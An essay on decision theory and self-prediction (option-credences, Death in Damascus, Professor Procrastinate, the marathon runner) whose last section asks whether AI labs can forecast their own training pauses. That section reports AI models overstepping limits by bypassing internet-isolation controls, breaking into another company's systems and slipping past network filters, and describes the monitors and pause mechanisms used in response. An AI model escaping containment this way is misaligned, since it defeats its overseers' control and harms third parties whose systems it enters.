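Joyce goes further. He holds that the diner still has a credence about her choice at seven, that she changes it as she thinks, and that deciding consists partly in changing it. He builds on the idea of epistemic freedom that David Velleman set out in 1989. Normally a person has to fit her beliefs to her evidence. But suppose a patient knows that a treatment works for exactly those people who are confident that it will. If he is confident, he has good evidence that it will work, and if he isn't, he has good evidence that it won't. Whichever belief he adopts, his evidence will then support it, so Velleman would say that he is free to adopt either.

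Joyce thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are like this. In passages that Liu and Price quote, he separates the decision to do something from the act itself. The diner is certain that if she decides on the white she will order it, so all her evidence about what she will order comes through evidence about what she will decide. While the two wines seem equally good, she is equally confident of deciding on either. As she comes to see the white as better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain that she will, she has decided. Because these beliefs are self-fulfilling, her evidence that she will make a particular decision grows along with her confidence that she will make it.

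In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) objects that accounts of this kind are open to counterexamples and depend on an unexplained ability to believe at will. The patient, for example, would be justified in feeling confident, but he may still lie awake doubting. If he could simply make himself confident, that ability would explain his freedom, and the point about justification would be redundant. Joyce's diner doesn't believe at will, since her confidence follows her comparison of the wines. But then the comparison seems to provide the explanation, and the result could be described as a growing intention rather than a belief. Fernandes proposes that a deliberating agent's beliefs must not settle how she will decide, though her decision must settle what she will do. That sounds closer to the weak thesis than to the strong one, because a credence of 1/2 doesn't settle how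 she will decide.

Joyce's model does not satisfy conditionalisation, even though his diner has a credence throughout. Under that rule, a new credence is a response to evidence the agent already has, whereas in his model the change of credence creates the evidence. Joyce raises the worry himself, noting that an agent who changes her mind seems to alter her beliefs "on the basis of no evidence whatever".

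On a more conventional account, the diner can update by conditionalising on what she notices about her own thinking. In the morning she might have been 80 per cent sure that she would order the white wine if it struck her at dinner that it goes better with fish. When it does strike her, she can raise her credence that she will order it to 80 per cent. This fits Hájek's remark that a person's credence in an option naturally rises or falls as its pros and cons come to mind.

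### Death in Damascus

In 1990, the philosopher Brian Skyrms published a detailed mathematical model of this kind of deliberation. As Hájek explains, an agent in the model starts with a credence for each option and uses these credences to calculate how good each option is. She then raises her credence in every option that is better than her present state of indecision, whose value is the average of the options' values weighted by her credences. She repeats both steps until she is virtually certain of one option or her credences stop changing.

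With the two wines, the starting credences hardly matter, because the white has a higher value whatever the diner expects to order. They do matter in a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will choose and arranged to wait there, and the man will survive only if he is in the other one. Suppose such predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city a person chooses.

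Suppose also that the man is leaning towards Aleppo, with a credence of 0.7 that he will go there. There is a 0.9 chance that Death is in Aleppo if the man goes there, and a 0.1 chance if he stays in Damascus. His overall credence that Death is in Aleppo is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. Death is already in one city or the other, and the man's choice can't change which. Causal decision theory evaluates each act by what it would bring about, so his leaning towards Aleppo gives him a reason to stay in Damascus, where his chance of survival is 0.66, compared with 0.34 in Aleppo.

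If survival is worth 100 and death 0, his state of indecision is worth 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 66, or 43.6. Damascus is worth 66, so he raises his credence that he will stay. But if he raises it too far, Aleppo becomes the better choice again:

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 34 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 58 | 42 |
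| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |

If he adjusts his credences in small enough steps, he will settle at 0.5 for each city, where neither looks better. The split can also be uneven. If the journey made going to Aleppo worse by 10, he would settle at a credence of about 44 per cent that he will go there.

Frank Arntzenius, who developed a related theory in 2008, treats such a resting point as the outcome of rational deliberation. In his view, deciding to do one thing or another with certain probabilities is just having those credences when deliberation ends. This contradicts the crowding-out thesis, since deliberation consists largely of revising option-credences and may end with the agent unsure what she will do. His theory doesn't explain how the man ends up on one road and not the other.

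The model also has a problem with Reflection. If the man knows how his deliberation works, he can foresee, while his credence is still 0.7, that it will settle at 0.5. By Reflection, it should then be 0.5 already. A diner who can foresee that her confidence in choosing the white will climb to near certainty should be nearly certain now, too. The model is therefore most plausible for people who can't tell in advance where their thinking will lead. If someone says "I'm only 60 per cent for taking the job, but I know I'll end up taking it", the 60 per cent is better understood as the strength of an inclination.

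### Do option-credences play any role in choosing?

Spohn left option-credences out of decision models mainly because they don't affect which act is best. He also argued that a decision model is meant to represent beliefs and desires that show up in a person's choices or preferences, and that nobody could work out her option-credences from either. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn later said privately that this second argument, more than the one about bets, makes the strong thesis intuitively plausible.

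Rabinowicz has three replies. The first is that uselessness is not a reason to discard something. The diner's credence may have been useful in the morning, when she was deciding whether to buy aspirin, and it needn't disappear once she has finished with it. Second, he suggests that option-credences help people ration their thought, mainly by letting them ignore options that are unlikely and also look poor. Without that restriction, a man might never seriously consider leaving his job because he is unlikely to leave, even if he is unlikely to leave only because he never considers it.

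The third reply comes from Death in Damascus, where the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo affects what he is inclined to do, and his inclination in turn affects the credence. Spohn answered that the second and third replies treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation. In his view, that process is an entirely different subject, decision theory is inadequate for it, and no adequate theory of it exists.

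This is a fair answer to the point about rationing one's thought, but it doesn't fully deal with Death in Damascus. Even at a single moment in his deliberation, the man can't say which city is better without an overall credence about where Death is. If his choice is evidence of where Death is, that credence implies a credence about his choice. Hájek makes the general point that causal decision theory needs option-credences whenever an agent's choice is correlated with facts that determine what her acts would bring about.

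Joyce's warning against reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do it" doesn't apply to the man. The fact that he is likely to go to Aleppo is evidence about where Death is waiting, but it isn't in itself a reason for or against going.

Levi accepts that causal decision theory and the strong thesis conflict in problems of this type, and concludes that causal decision theory is mistaken. He holds that if deliberation crowds out prediction, the well-known puzzles about predictors are not proper decision problems. In the theories he thinks survive, an agent evaluates an option using only the probabilities of its consequences given that the agent takes it. By that method the man has a 0.1 chance of survival in either city, so he can be indifferent between them without estimating which he will choose. Whether option-credences have a role in choosing therefore depends partly on which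 decision theory is right, and anyone using Spohn's argument against causal decision theorists can't assume that these credences have no role.

Causal decision theorists still rely on this kind of dependence. Fusco (2023) defends their theory against a formal proof by the philosopher Adam Elga, partly by drawing on the consequences of what she calls decision dependence. She cites Skyrms as well as Gibbard and Harper.

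Hájek also gives examples from game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals that coordinate what they do, and the standard presentation assumes that every player knows the probabilities of everyone's actions, including her own. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether the results that depend on this assumption could hold without it. Hájek also mentions theories in which players allow for a tiny chance that someone's hand will slip, but these are less of a threat to the strong thesis, because a slip is a failure to do what one has chosen and the thesis is about the choice.

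Hájek also replies more broadly that the main role of a credence is to represent how uncertain a person is, rather than to guide her choices. Her uncertainty also matters for what she infers and what she believes outright. Levi sees no use for a probability that can't guide choices. He accepts that there are other measures of belief, and favours one due to the economist G. L. S. Shackle, but he thinks these measures aren't probabilities. If Levi is right, the diner who is evenly torn between the wines may have no probability for choosing either. But she would still be uncertain, and she could still be surprised if she asked for petrol.

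### Later choices without the ban

If people can have credences about the options they are deciding between, there is no ban on such credences to extend to later choices. The diner can think in the morning that she is as likely to order the red wine as the white, and keep that credence until her deliberation gives her a reason to change it.

She can also have definite credences about later choices that depend on what she is deciding now. Under the strong thesis, the woman wondering whether to hire a running trainer could say only that her chance of running the marathon was between 0.2 and 0.6, a range that didn't settle whether she should book the hotel. If she can be 75 per cent sure that she will hire him, her chance of running is 0.5, and the hotel is worth booking. If she leans further towards hiring him and becomes 90 per cent sure that she will, her chance of running rises to 0.56.

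Present and later choices would still differ in how a person may change her credences about them. Joyce (2007) claims in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that a deliberating agent can create evidence strong enough to outweigh her earlier evidence, but only about acts immediately available to her. So the diner can become sure which wine she will choose tonight by deliberating tonight, but she can't normally become sure of next Tuesday's choice that way.

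Sobel points out that ordinary deliberation is mostly about what to do tomorrow or later, so people need to know how likely they are to carry out their plans. Rabinowicz replies that even defenders of the strong thesis would accept this. They deny only that a person can predict a choice while she is making it, and they allow that she can predict whether she will carry it out. On either view, a man choosing tonight between running before work and running after it can take into account that he has slept through his alarm twice this week.

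## Is it a mistake to predict one's future self as one would another person?

In a 1986 article, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, has plenty of time, and could write the review if he accepted. But he would keep putting it off, and the book might never be reviewed. Moral philosophers have argued ever since about whether he should accept.

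Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting without writing it is worth 0, and declining is worth 5, because someone slightly less suitable will write it instead. Let p be his credence that he will write the review if he accepts. Accepting is then worth 10 × p, which is more than 5 only if p is more than 0.5. If his record suggests a credence of 0.3, accepting is worth only 3 and he should decline.

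Procrastinate is choosing now whether to accept and will choose later whether to write the review, so Levi and most other defenders of the crowding-out thesis would let him estimate p as he would for a colleague. Some philosophers object to this estimate. Whether he writes the review is up to him, and they think he avoids responsibility for it if he merely forecasts what he will do. Their objection has little to do with bets or the laws of probability.

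### Actualism and possibilism

Jackson and Pargetter thought Procrastinate should decline. They defended actualism, the view that an option is as good as what would in fact happen if the agent took it. Procrastinate wouldn't write the review, so accepting would be worth 0. Possibilists, as Louise defines the view, think the best option is the one with the best possible outcome. He could accept and then write the review, which would be worth 10, so they think he should accept.

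*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter as adding that the answer depends on which options one is asking about. Accepting is worse than declining, but accepting and then writing the review is better than either. A friend could therefore tell Procrastinate that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept. On this view, both statements can be true because they answer questions about different sets of options. This is close to Levi's point that a whole plan needn't be an option for someone who can only choose its first step.

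Actualists and possibilists disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do given all the facts, including facts about what he would do later. He doesn't have those facts when the invitation arrives. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, asks what a person should do given only his evidence about his later conduct. The threshold of 0.5 comes from Jackson's 2014 answer to that question, which is to take the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that, judging by his record, the chance that Procrastinate would write the review is 0.3, but he would in fact write it. An actualist would say that accepting was the right act, though he had good reason to decline.

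This may still seem to let him off too lightly. White quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who points out that if someone says you ought to save a drowning child, "but I'm not gonna" is no reply. White agrees that a person's present unwillingness to do something doesn't remove her reasons to do it. But that leaves open whether her likely unwillingness next month can affect what she should do today.

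The expected-value approach can also favour the harder option. In another of White's examples, a man who has committed a serious crime stands outside a police station. He knows that if he goes in, he will probably leave without confessing. Suppose that confessing is worth 100, a failed attempt is worth −5, and his chance of confessing if he goes in is 10 per cent. The expected value of going in is then 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so he should try.

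### The marathon and the lottery

Berislav Marušić's 2015 book *Evidence and Agency* is about people who decide to do something despite good evidence that they will fail. His main example is a person thinking of running a marathon, which will take months of training. *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova's 2016 reply to Hájek, retells it with a runner who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. She goes against her evidence if she believes that she will keep this one, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

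Someone who wants to do something difficult seems to have to be irrational or insincere, or else give up on it. People who marry or try to stop smoking are often in this position. Vavova also mentions women considering a career in philosophy, where by one estimate women held only 16.6 per cent of full-time posts.

Now suppose the runner has always kept her exercise resolutions but can enter the race only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is 30 per cent. A bookmaker who wants only to predict whether she will run should offer the same odds in both cases. Marušić and Vavova think the runner herself should regard them differently, because she can decide to keep training but can't decide to win a lottery.

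According to Vavova, if the runner treats her resolution like a lottery ticket, she makes a factual mistake, because whether she keeps going is up to her. She also makes a practical mistake, because she plans as if she couldn't control something she can, and she may bring about the failure she expects. Vavova grants that the runner can adopt the bookmaker's view of herself, but thinks this means treating herself as a stranger and implicitly denying her own agency.

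A gloomy forecast can fulfil itself, but it is harder to say what factual mistake it involves. The runner can think that she has a 30 per cent chance of keeping her resolution and also that keeping it is entirely up to her.

White makes a similar point against Marušić's charge of "epistemic evasion", which means using evidence to settle a question about what one will do when one should settle it by making a decision. Suppose a man would like to telephone his mother on Mother's Day. He could be kind for the whole call, but he expects to say something cruel once she starts asking about his love life, so he emails her instead. He thinks he can't settle his tone on the phone by deciding now, because he expects to abandon any such decision during the call. He can still accept that he would be choosing his words and would be to blame for them. White agrees with Marušić that something is wrong if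 a person can't count on his own decisions. But White thinks the man has this problem whether or not he takes it into account.

Marušić leaves some room for caution. Schwenkler and Bierson explain in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* that he lets people consider how *difficult* an act will be, but not how *likely* they are to give up. Someone can decide to keep drinking coffee because stopping would be unpleasant and interfere with her work. Marušić also allows a habitual gambler to stay away from casinos because he would probably gamble there. The gambler has already decided not to gamble, and uses the forecast only to work out how to carry that decision out.

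Schwenkler and Bierson object that neither distinction covers the Mother's Day call. The man may not find it very hard to be polite, and still expect to stop trying. Professor Procrastinate is like him, since he may find the review easy enough to write but still won't write it.

### "I will, though there is a chance that I won't"

In *Agency and Evidence* (2022), Marušić and Schwenkler restate the problem with more favourable odds. The runner now has an 80 per cent chance of winning a place, and an 80 per cent chance of running the race if she wins one and nothing outside her control prevents her. She can decide to run *if* she gets a place, but she can't decide to run *if* she runs. She can also make an exception for an injured ankle, because an injury would give her a reason not to run. But if she says she will run unless she doesn't feel like it, she hasn't really decided to run, because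 merely wanting to stay in bed wouldn't give her a reason not to.

Marušić and Schwenkler also object to using probabilities to choose a way of training. The runner could train alone, join a group at an expensive gym, or join the group and hire a trainer. Suppose she joins the group without the trainer because she calculates that this gives her an 80 per cent chance of running the marathon, and that a trainer would add too little to justify the price. She would have to conclude, "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't." They find this incoherent. In their view, a prediction is meant to match facts that don't depend on the reasoning behind it, whereas a decision is meant to make something true.

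That account explains well how deciding differs from predicting, but the runner still has to choose how to train. Marušić and Schwenkler recommend reasoning in which she notes that she will be "much better able" to complete the race if she joins a group. To know whether the gym is worth the money, she needs some idea of how much better. She should probably pay if joining raises her chance of finishing from 30 to 80 per cent, but probably not if it raises it from 78 to 80. They could reply that she is comparing the difficulty of the two routes, but she cares about difficulty mainly because it affects whether she will finish.

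The sentence Marušić and Schwenkler find incoherent is close to things people say without embarrassment, such as "I'm going to run it, though I may not manage". They hold that to intend something is partly to believe that one will do it. Someone who separates intention from belief, as Ramsey did on Liu and Price's reading, can take the first half of the sentence to express an intention and the second half a credence. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that a person's intentions and beliefs must still fit together. That seems right, since it would be odd to intend something one was certain not to do. It is less clear that a 20 per cent doubt makes them clash.

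They themselves accept that the doubt has some effect. The runner's decision may be sound, they say, but the 20 per cent chance of failure prevents her from *knowing* that she will run. They compare her to someone who does a long calculation by hand and gets it right, but doesn't know the answer because she has evidence that she often makes mistakes in such calculations. But this comparison suggests that the runner should have a credence about whether she will run. Someone who gets one long calculation in five wrong should not only stop claiming to know the answer, but also be about 80 per cent confident of it and check it before spending money based on it.

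Vavova takes a milder view than Marušić in his book. She thinks that deliberation complicates prediction but does not replace it, and that a person deciding whether to do something hard should look at the statistics. A smoker who ignores how many people fail may try to stop without support or in the middle of a crisis, and so make failure almost certain. But Vavova thinks a 70 per cent chance of giving up should not mean the same to a runner as a 70 per cent chance of losing a lottery.

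Vavova sketches two ways it might differ. The runner could accept that the objective chance of her giving up is 70 per cent and still be less than 70 per cent confident that she will, because it is up to her. As Vavova acknowledges, this violates the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that a person who knows the objective chance of something should match her credence to it. Alternatively, the runner's record could be weaker evidence than the lottery's published odds, so she should be less sure of the figure. This suggestion is sensible, since she may care more about this resolution than about the earlier ones. But the bookmaker should also trust a handful of old resolutions less than a lottery's rules, so the suggestion doesn't explain why the runner should think about her chances differently from the bookmaker.

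### Onlookers and next Tuesday's dinner

Hájek had already objected to arguments of this kind. Louise sets out one version, in which predicting one's own act means treating oneself as an object that outside causes push around. Hájek replies that onlookers who predict someone's act would then be treating that person as an object too. But a friend who is fairly sure that the diner will order the red doesn't think of her as an object, and he may reach his forecast by imagining himself in her place and considering her reasons. The diner can also estimate what she will eat next Tuesday while knowing that she will be free to choose it.

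Vavova answers that the bookmaker does ignore the runner's agency, just as the runner does when she predicts her own failure. This is harmless when the bookmaker does it, since a bookmaker only wants to know what will happen, but not when someone is working out what to do. Marušić had taken the narrower view that a forecast can disrespect a friend's agency but not a stranger's, and Vavova sees no need for that limit. If a person is deciding what her future self will do, it is a mistake to view that self as the bookmaker would, but it may not be a mistake if she only wants a prediction.

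Vavova's answer handles idle curiosity about next Tuesday's dinner, but Procrastinate is predicting and deciding at once. He wants to predict whether he would write the review because he is deciding whether to accept it. If this counts as prediction, he can use his record as it stands, but if it counts as deciding what his future self will do, he has to treat his record differently from a colleague's. The natural solution is to ask of each choice whether he is making it now. He is now deciding whether to accept, but whether to write is a later choice, so he can predict it. But then Vavova's answer gives him no reason to distrust his estimate.

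Schwenkler and Bierson argue that people should judge their own reliability by the standard they use for others. If a friend asks you whom to hire, you will consider which candidates tend to let people down. Suppose somebody offers you a well-paid job as a firefighter, and you know that you are much less brave than the person who will get it if you refuse. It would be strange to consider cowardice when recommending somebody else for the job but not when deciding whether to take it yourself. The main concern is what happens to the people in the burning building if you aren't brave, rather than how hard it is to be brave.

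The argument carries extra weight because Schwenkler also co-wrote *Agency and Evidence*. It doesn't show that a person is like an onlooker to herself in every way. The would-be firefighter can resolve to be brave, and perhaps train himself to be, but he can't do either for another candidate. Schwenkler and Bierson also leave open whether someone who has wholeheartedly decided to do something can still believe that she won't, but a person still considering the job has made no such decision.

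### Two versions of Pierre

Even if people are entitled to predict their own lapses, they can misuse the predictions. White imagines Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, while he can use it to impress a popular crowd. He may be right on a simple expected-value calculation, since telling it later would bring him no benefit, but he seems to be making an excuse.

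In a second version, Pierre expects that if he doesn't tell the secret now, he will blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm. White thinks this could justify telling it now. Pierre makes the same prediction and does the same thing in both versions, but for different reasons. In the first, he wants to be popular, which was never a good enough reason to betray a friend. In the second, he is trying to protect his friend's reputation, which he would also do by keeping quiet for ever.

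White turns this into a rule against opportunism. A person who expects to fail at the best course may settle for the second best, but only for reasons that don't also favour the second best over the best. Otherwise she could use her own faults to get benefits that a more reliable person would have to give up. The man who emails his mother follows this rule, because he wants to spare her feelings, and a kind phone call would also do that.

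White's rule can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose that 3 of the 5 points for declining come from the book's getting a decent review, and 2 from a lecture fee that he would have to turn down if he accepted. The fee is a reason to decline even when the alternative is accepting and writing the review, so by White's rule it can't help to justify declining. He should then accept if 10 × p is more than 3, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. With a credence of 0.4, he should decline by the ordinary calculation but accept by White's.

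That result is hard to believe. Procrastinate would be giving up the fee for a review that he probably won't write. Schwenkler and Bierson raise the same difficulty with an example in which a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it. To register, you would have to miss your child's piano recital, and you probably wouldn't keep up the training. By White's rule, the recital can't count at all as a reason to refuse, a result they call "incredible".

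They think that the first Pierre goes wrong because he treats his friend's trust as one more benefit to weigh. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, they hold that an obligation rules out acting for certain reasons, whatever a person expects to do later. Leanne, by contrast, has a friend who tells her a funny but harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it for the evening. If she is nearly sure to lose the bet, she may as well tell the secret when it will get a good laugh. She would be using her weakness much as Pierre does, but without betraying anyone.

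This explanation seems better than White's, and it also fits Procrastinate. Before he accepts, he can decline because he is likely to fail. Once he has promised to write the review, he can't drop it just because he finds something more interesting that he is more likely to finish. Obligations can have exceptions, and Schwenkler and Bierson allow a recovering gambling addict to break a promise to attend a party when he finds out that it will be in a casino and his family's savings are at risk. They could presumably also excuse the second Pierre, if the harm he is trying to prevent is serious enough.

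White gives another case, which involves no obligation to other people. Patty is trying to stop smoking. She keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again and would then have to spend $10 on another packet. Something is wrong with this reasoning, although it would be a fine reason to keep an expensive ashtray. Unlike the ashtray, the cigarettes make her more likely to start again. White isn't sure whether explaining the difference requires a special rule, since even a small increase in Patty's chance of stopping may be worth far more than $10.

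### When the prediction is welcome

Most of these examples are about people who expect to let themselves down. Hieronymi starts instead with people who expect to do what they think they should. She wrote the draft in April 2026 and gave it as a talk to the Aristotelian Society in London that May.

Like Moran, Hieronymi distinguishes predicting what one will do from deciding it. But she thinks a prediction can help with a decision. For example, a tennis player who expects to lose a match anyway might throw it to save her strength. Hieronymi concludes that we don't need the popular image of two standpoints, one for predicting and one for deciding, that a person can't occupy at the same time.

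She also distinguishes how likely something is from whether one can do anything about it. A person with a certain genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness whatever they do, and can only plan around it. Someone else may be certain that they will accept a job and also know that they will get it only if they decide to take it. This suggests an answer to Vavova's puzzle about the marathon. The runner can give herself a 30 per cent chance both of winning the lottery and of keeping up her training, but she can improve her chance of keeping up her training by finding a training partner, whereas she can only wait for the lottery result.

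Confidence in one's own resolve can also be a good reason to begin something, as it was for Hieronymi's whistle-blower. Procrastinate lacks that confidence, but if it is reasonable to adopt a child partly because one expects to remain devoted to it, it can't be wrong in itself for him to decline a review because he expects to put off writing it.

Hieronymi extends this to present choices. Suppose a close friend assures you that you will decide to adopt, and you believe her completely. You still have to decide, because you haven't yet seen your reasons as she thinks you will come to see them. As you work through the decision, your confidence in her prediction is more likely to grow than to disappear. If so, even the weak thesis is false, because you can be certain of a choice while you are making it. A defender of the thesis could reply that you are less than certain, or that you have already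 decided. Procrastinate's case doesn't depend on this stronger claim, since he is predicting a later choice and isn't certain of it.

Hieronymi thinks trouble begins when a person expects to make a choice she now rejects. A mother believes she should let her child cry but knows she will give in. Her reasons support one future and her evidence supports another, but only one can happen. *Decision and Prediction* (Hieronymi 2026), the handout for the talk, goes through the possible responses. The mother could leave the room and let her partner take over, which changes the prediction, or she could resolve to be firm. Procrastinate could also resolve to be firm, but Hieronymi thinks this would be irresponsible, given his record, and that he should decline.

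The mother who hands over to her partner is planning around her own later choice. When all is well, a person who thinks it best to let a child cry can count on herself to do it. This mother has to treat the choice as if someone else would make it. Hieronymi regards having to do this as a defect, an ordinary form of weakness of will. But the defect lies in the mother's unreliability, and she makes the best of it by predicting it.

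Marušić thinks the mother should treat her past failures as evidence that letting the child cry is difficult, and plan accordingly. Hieronymi agrees, but thinks the mother can also treat them as evidence that she will give in. Letting the child cry might be the easiest course if she could rely on herself to stick to it, so difficulty isn't quite the problem. Hieronymi seems right about this, and her account also fits the firefighter and the Mother's Day call.

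She admits that she may still owe Marušić an answer to his original problem. Procrastinate can decline, but some people can't easily accept a second-best option. A man about to marry who thinks he has only a 30 per cent chance of staying faithful can't honestly promise fidelity as if he had no doubts. He could honestly promise to do his best, but his fiancée may reasonably want more. He can have this credence, and perhaps he should, but that leaves open how he could sincerely promise to be faithful.

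### Which view fits Ramsey's "dissociating"?

Ramsey thought that a person could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" only by dissociating her future self. Vavova's description of someone who treats herself as a stranger sounds like the same idea. But Vavova says that a person who does this while deciding what to do makes a mistake, whereas Ramsey's footnote contains no hint of criticism.

If "dissociating" from one's future self means treating it as someone one can't count on, Ramsey was wrong to say that a person can ask his question *only* in this way. A whistle-blower may ask whether she will be able to keep it up and conclude that she certainly will, without treating her future self as unreliable. The word might seem to fit Hieronymi's mother, though, who treats her later choice as if someone else would make it.

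Ramsey's remark is more plausible if a person dissociates her future self just by regarding the later choice as one she can't settle now. The man who emails his mother does this, and White argues that he can do it without disowning what he would say on the phone. The first Pierre goes further by setting aside the loyalty that ought to govern what he does today, which Ramsey's footnote doesn't require. Patty can likewise ask whether she will be able to stay off cigarettes, put her chances at 30 per cent, and still throw hers away.

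## Can an AI lab put a probability on its own later pause?

Companies, like people, have reason to wonder whether they will keep their resolutions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, interrupted or delayed training their most capable models because they wanted better safeguards first. Both have described circumstances in which they would stop again. Investors, regulators and rival labs would like to know how likely that is, and the people with the best information are those who would make the decision.

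### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses began with an incident in July. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece.

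On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, a threshold in the company's own safety rules. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

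The next pause followed a smaller escape on 20 September, when an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as having "subsequently decided" to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted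 in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. By September, the events of the previous few months had convinced its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft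 and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

### What would make them stop again

Some of the conditions the two companies have announced leave nobody a choice. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in November, if a research model reaches the internet, a monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. OpenAI's August rules leave staff a good deal of choice. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity".

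The broadest condition comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers risks of "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that threshold. It paused much of the work on Astra but allowed some training to continue under its strictest security. By November it had rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for hacking. So reaching the threshold did not end development, which is consistent with a pause that lasts only until the safeguards are ready.

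Anthropic's condition for stopping depends on what its leaders believe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

None of these statements includes a probability. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that in September OpenAI did not rule out further temporary pauses as its models became more capable. That is compatible with either a 2 or a 98 per cent chance of another pause. The weak thesis forbids only certainty about one's options, so it would let a lab say this at any time.

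A lab may be deciding today whether to pause, estimating whether its leaders will pause next year, or writing the rule those leaders are meant to follow. Whether it could coherently give a probability of pausing depends on which of these it is doing.

### Deciding today

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Suppose someone at the meeting had asked him how likely OpenAI was to pause.

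If he was already weighing whether to pause, then under the strong thesis he couldn't put a probability on pausing. He could still estimate how likely a rival was to join if OpenAI paused first, or how much safer the next model would be after a month's delay, and he needs those estimates to choose. A journalist, or an employee with no part in the decision, could put the chance of a pause at 40 per cent.

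The ban would also cover some forecasts about the industry, because they limit the probability a lab can give to its own pause. Hájek points out that a man who is 90 per cent sure he will go somewhere on holiday can't be more than 90 per cent sure that he will go to Italy. Similarly, suppose Altman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some other lab will pause this year if OpenAI doesn't. If he then says he is 90 per cent sure that at least one lab will pause, he implies that OpenAI is 80 per cent likely to pause, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

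Joyce would let him give a figure, even one that departs from the evidence of what OpenAI had done before, but only for acts that depend exclusively on what the decision-maker decides. A company's decision has to pass through many people and machines before anything stops. In September, monitors noticed the agent's escape within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job didn't stop until two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Stopping a single job now comes close to depending only on OpenAI's decision.

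A long pause is different because the lab has to keep deciding to continue it. Anthropic decided in November to delay pretraining by *at least* six weeks, so it will have to choose in January whether to begin. Until then, it can treat that decision as a later choice and estimate how likely it is to wait until March.

### Forecasting what later leaders will do

Levi held that a person can predict her own later choices the same way she predicts other people's. A lab's later choices may be made by other people, since its leaders can change. So almost everyone in the debate would let a lab say today that it has a 30 per cent chance of pausing next year, as long as the figure doesn't depend on something the lab is now deciding.

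Finding a good estimate is harder. *北京商报* counted OpenAI's September pause as the company's second in three months. If pauses came at random, at a steady rate of two every three months, the chance of at least one in the next three months would be about 86 per cent. But that window was chosen because both pauses fell in it. If they were the only pauses in the first eleven months of 2026, the rate over that longer period would give a chance of only about 42 per cent.

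The count also depends on the definition of a pause. OpenAI's suspension of research work in July and its decision to hold back a finished model might both qualify. According to the same Chinese report, Anthropic had paused non-essential training months before the delay that made the news, as part of its response to escapes in its own security tests. A lab publishing a forecast would have to specify which models the pause covers and for how long, or it could later claim that almost any interruption proved the forecast correct.

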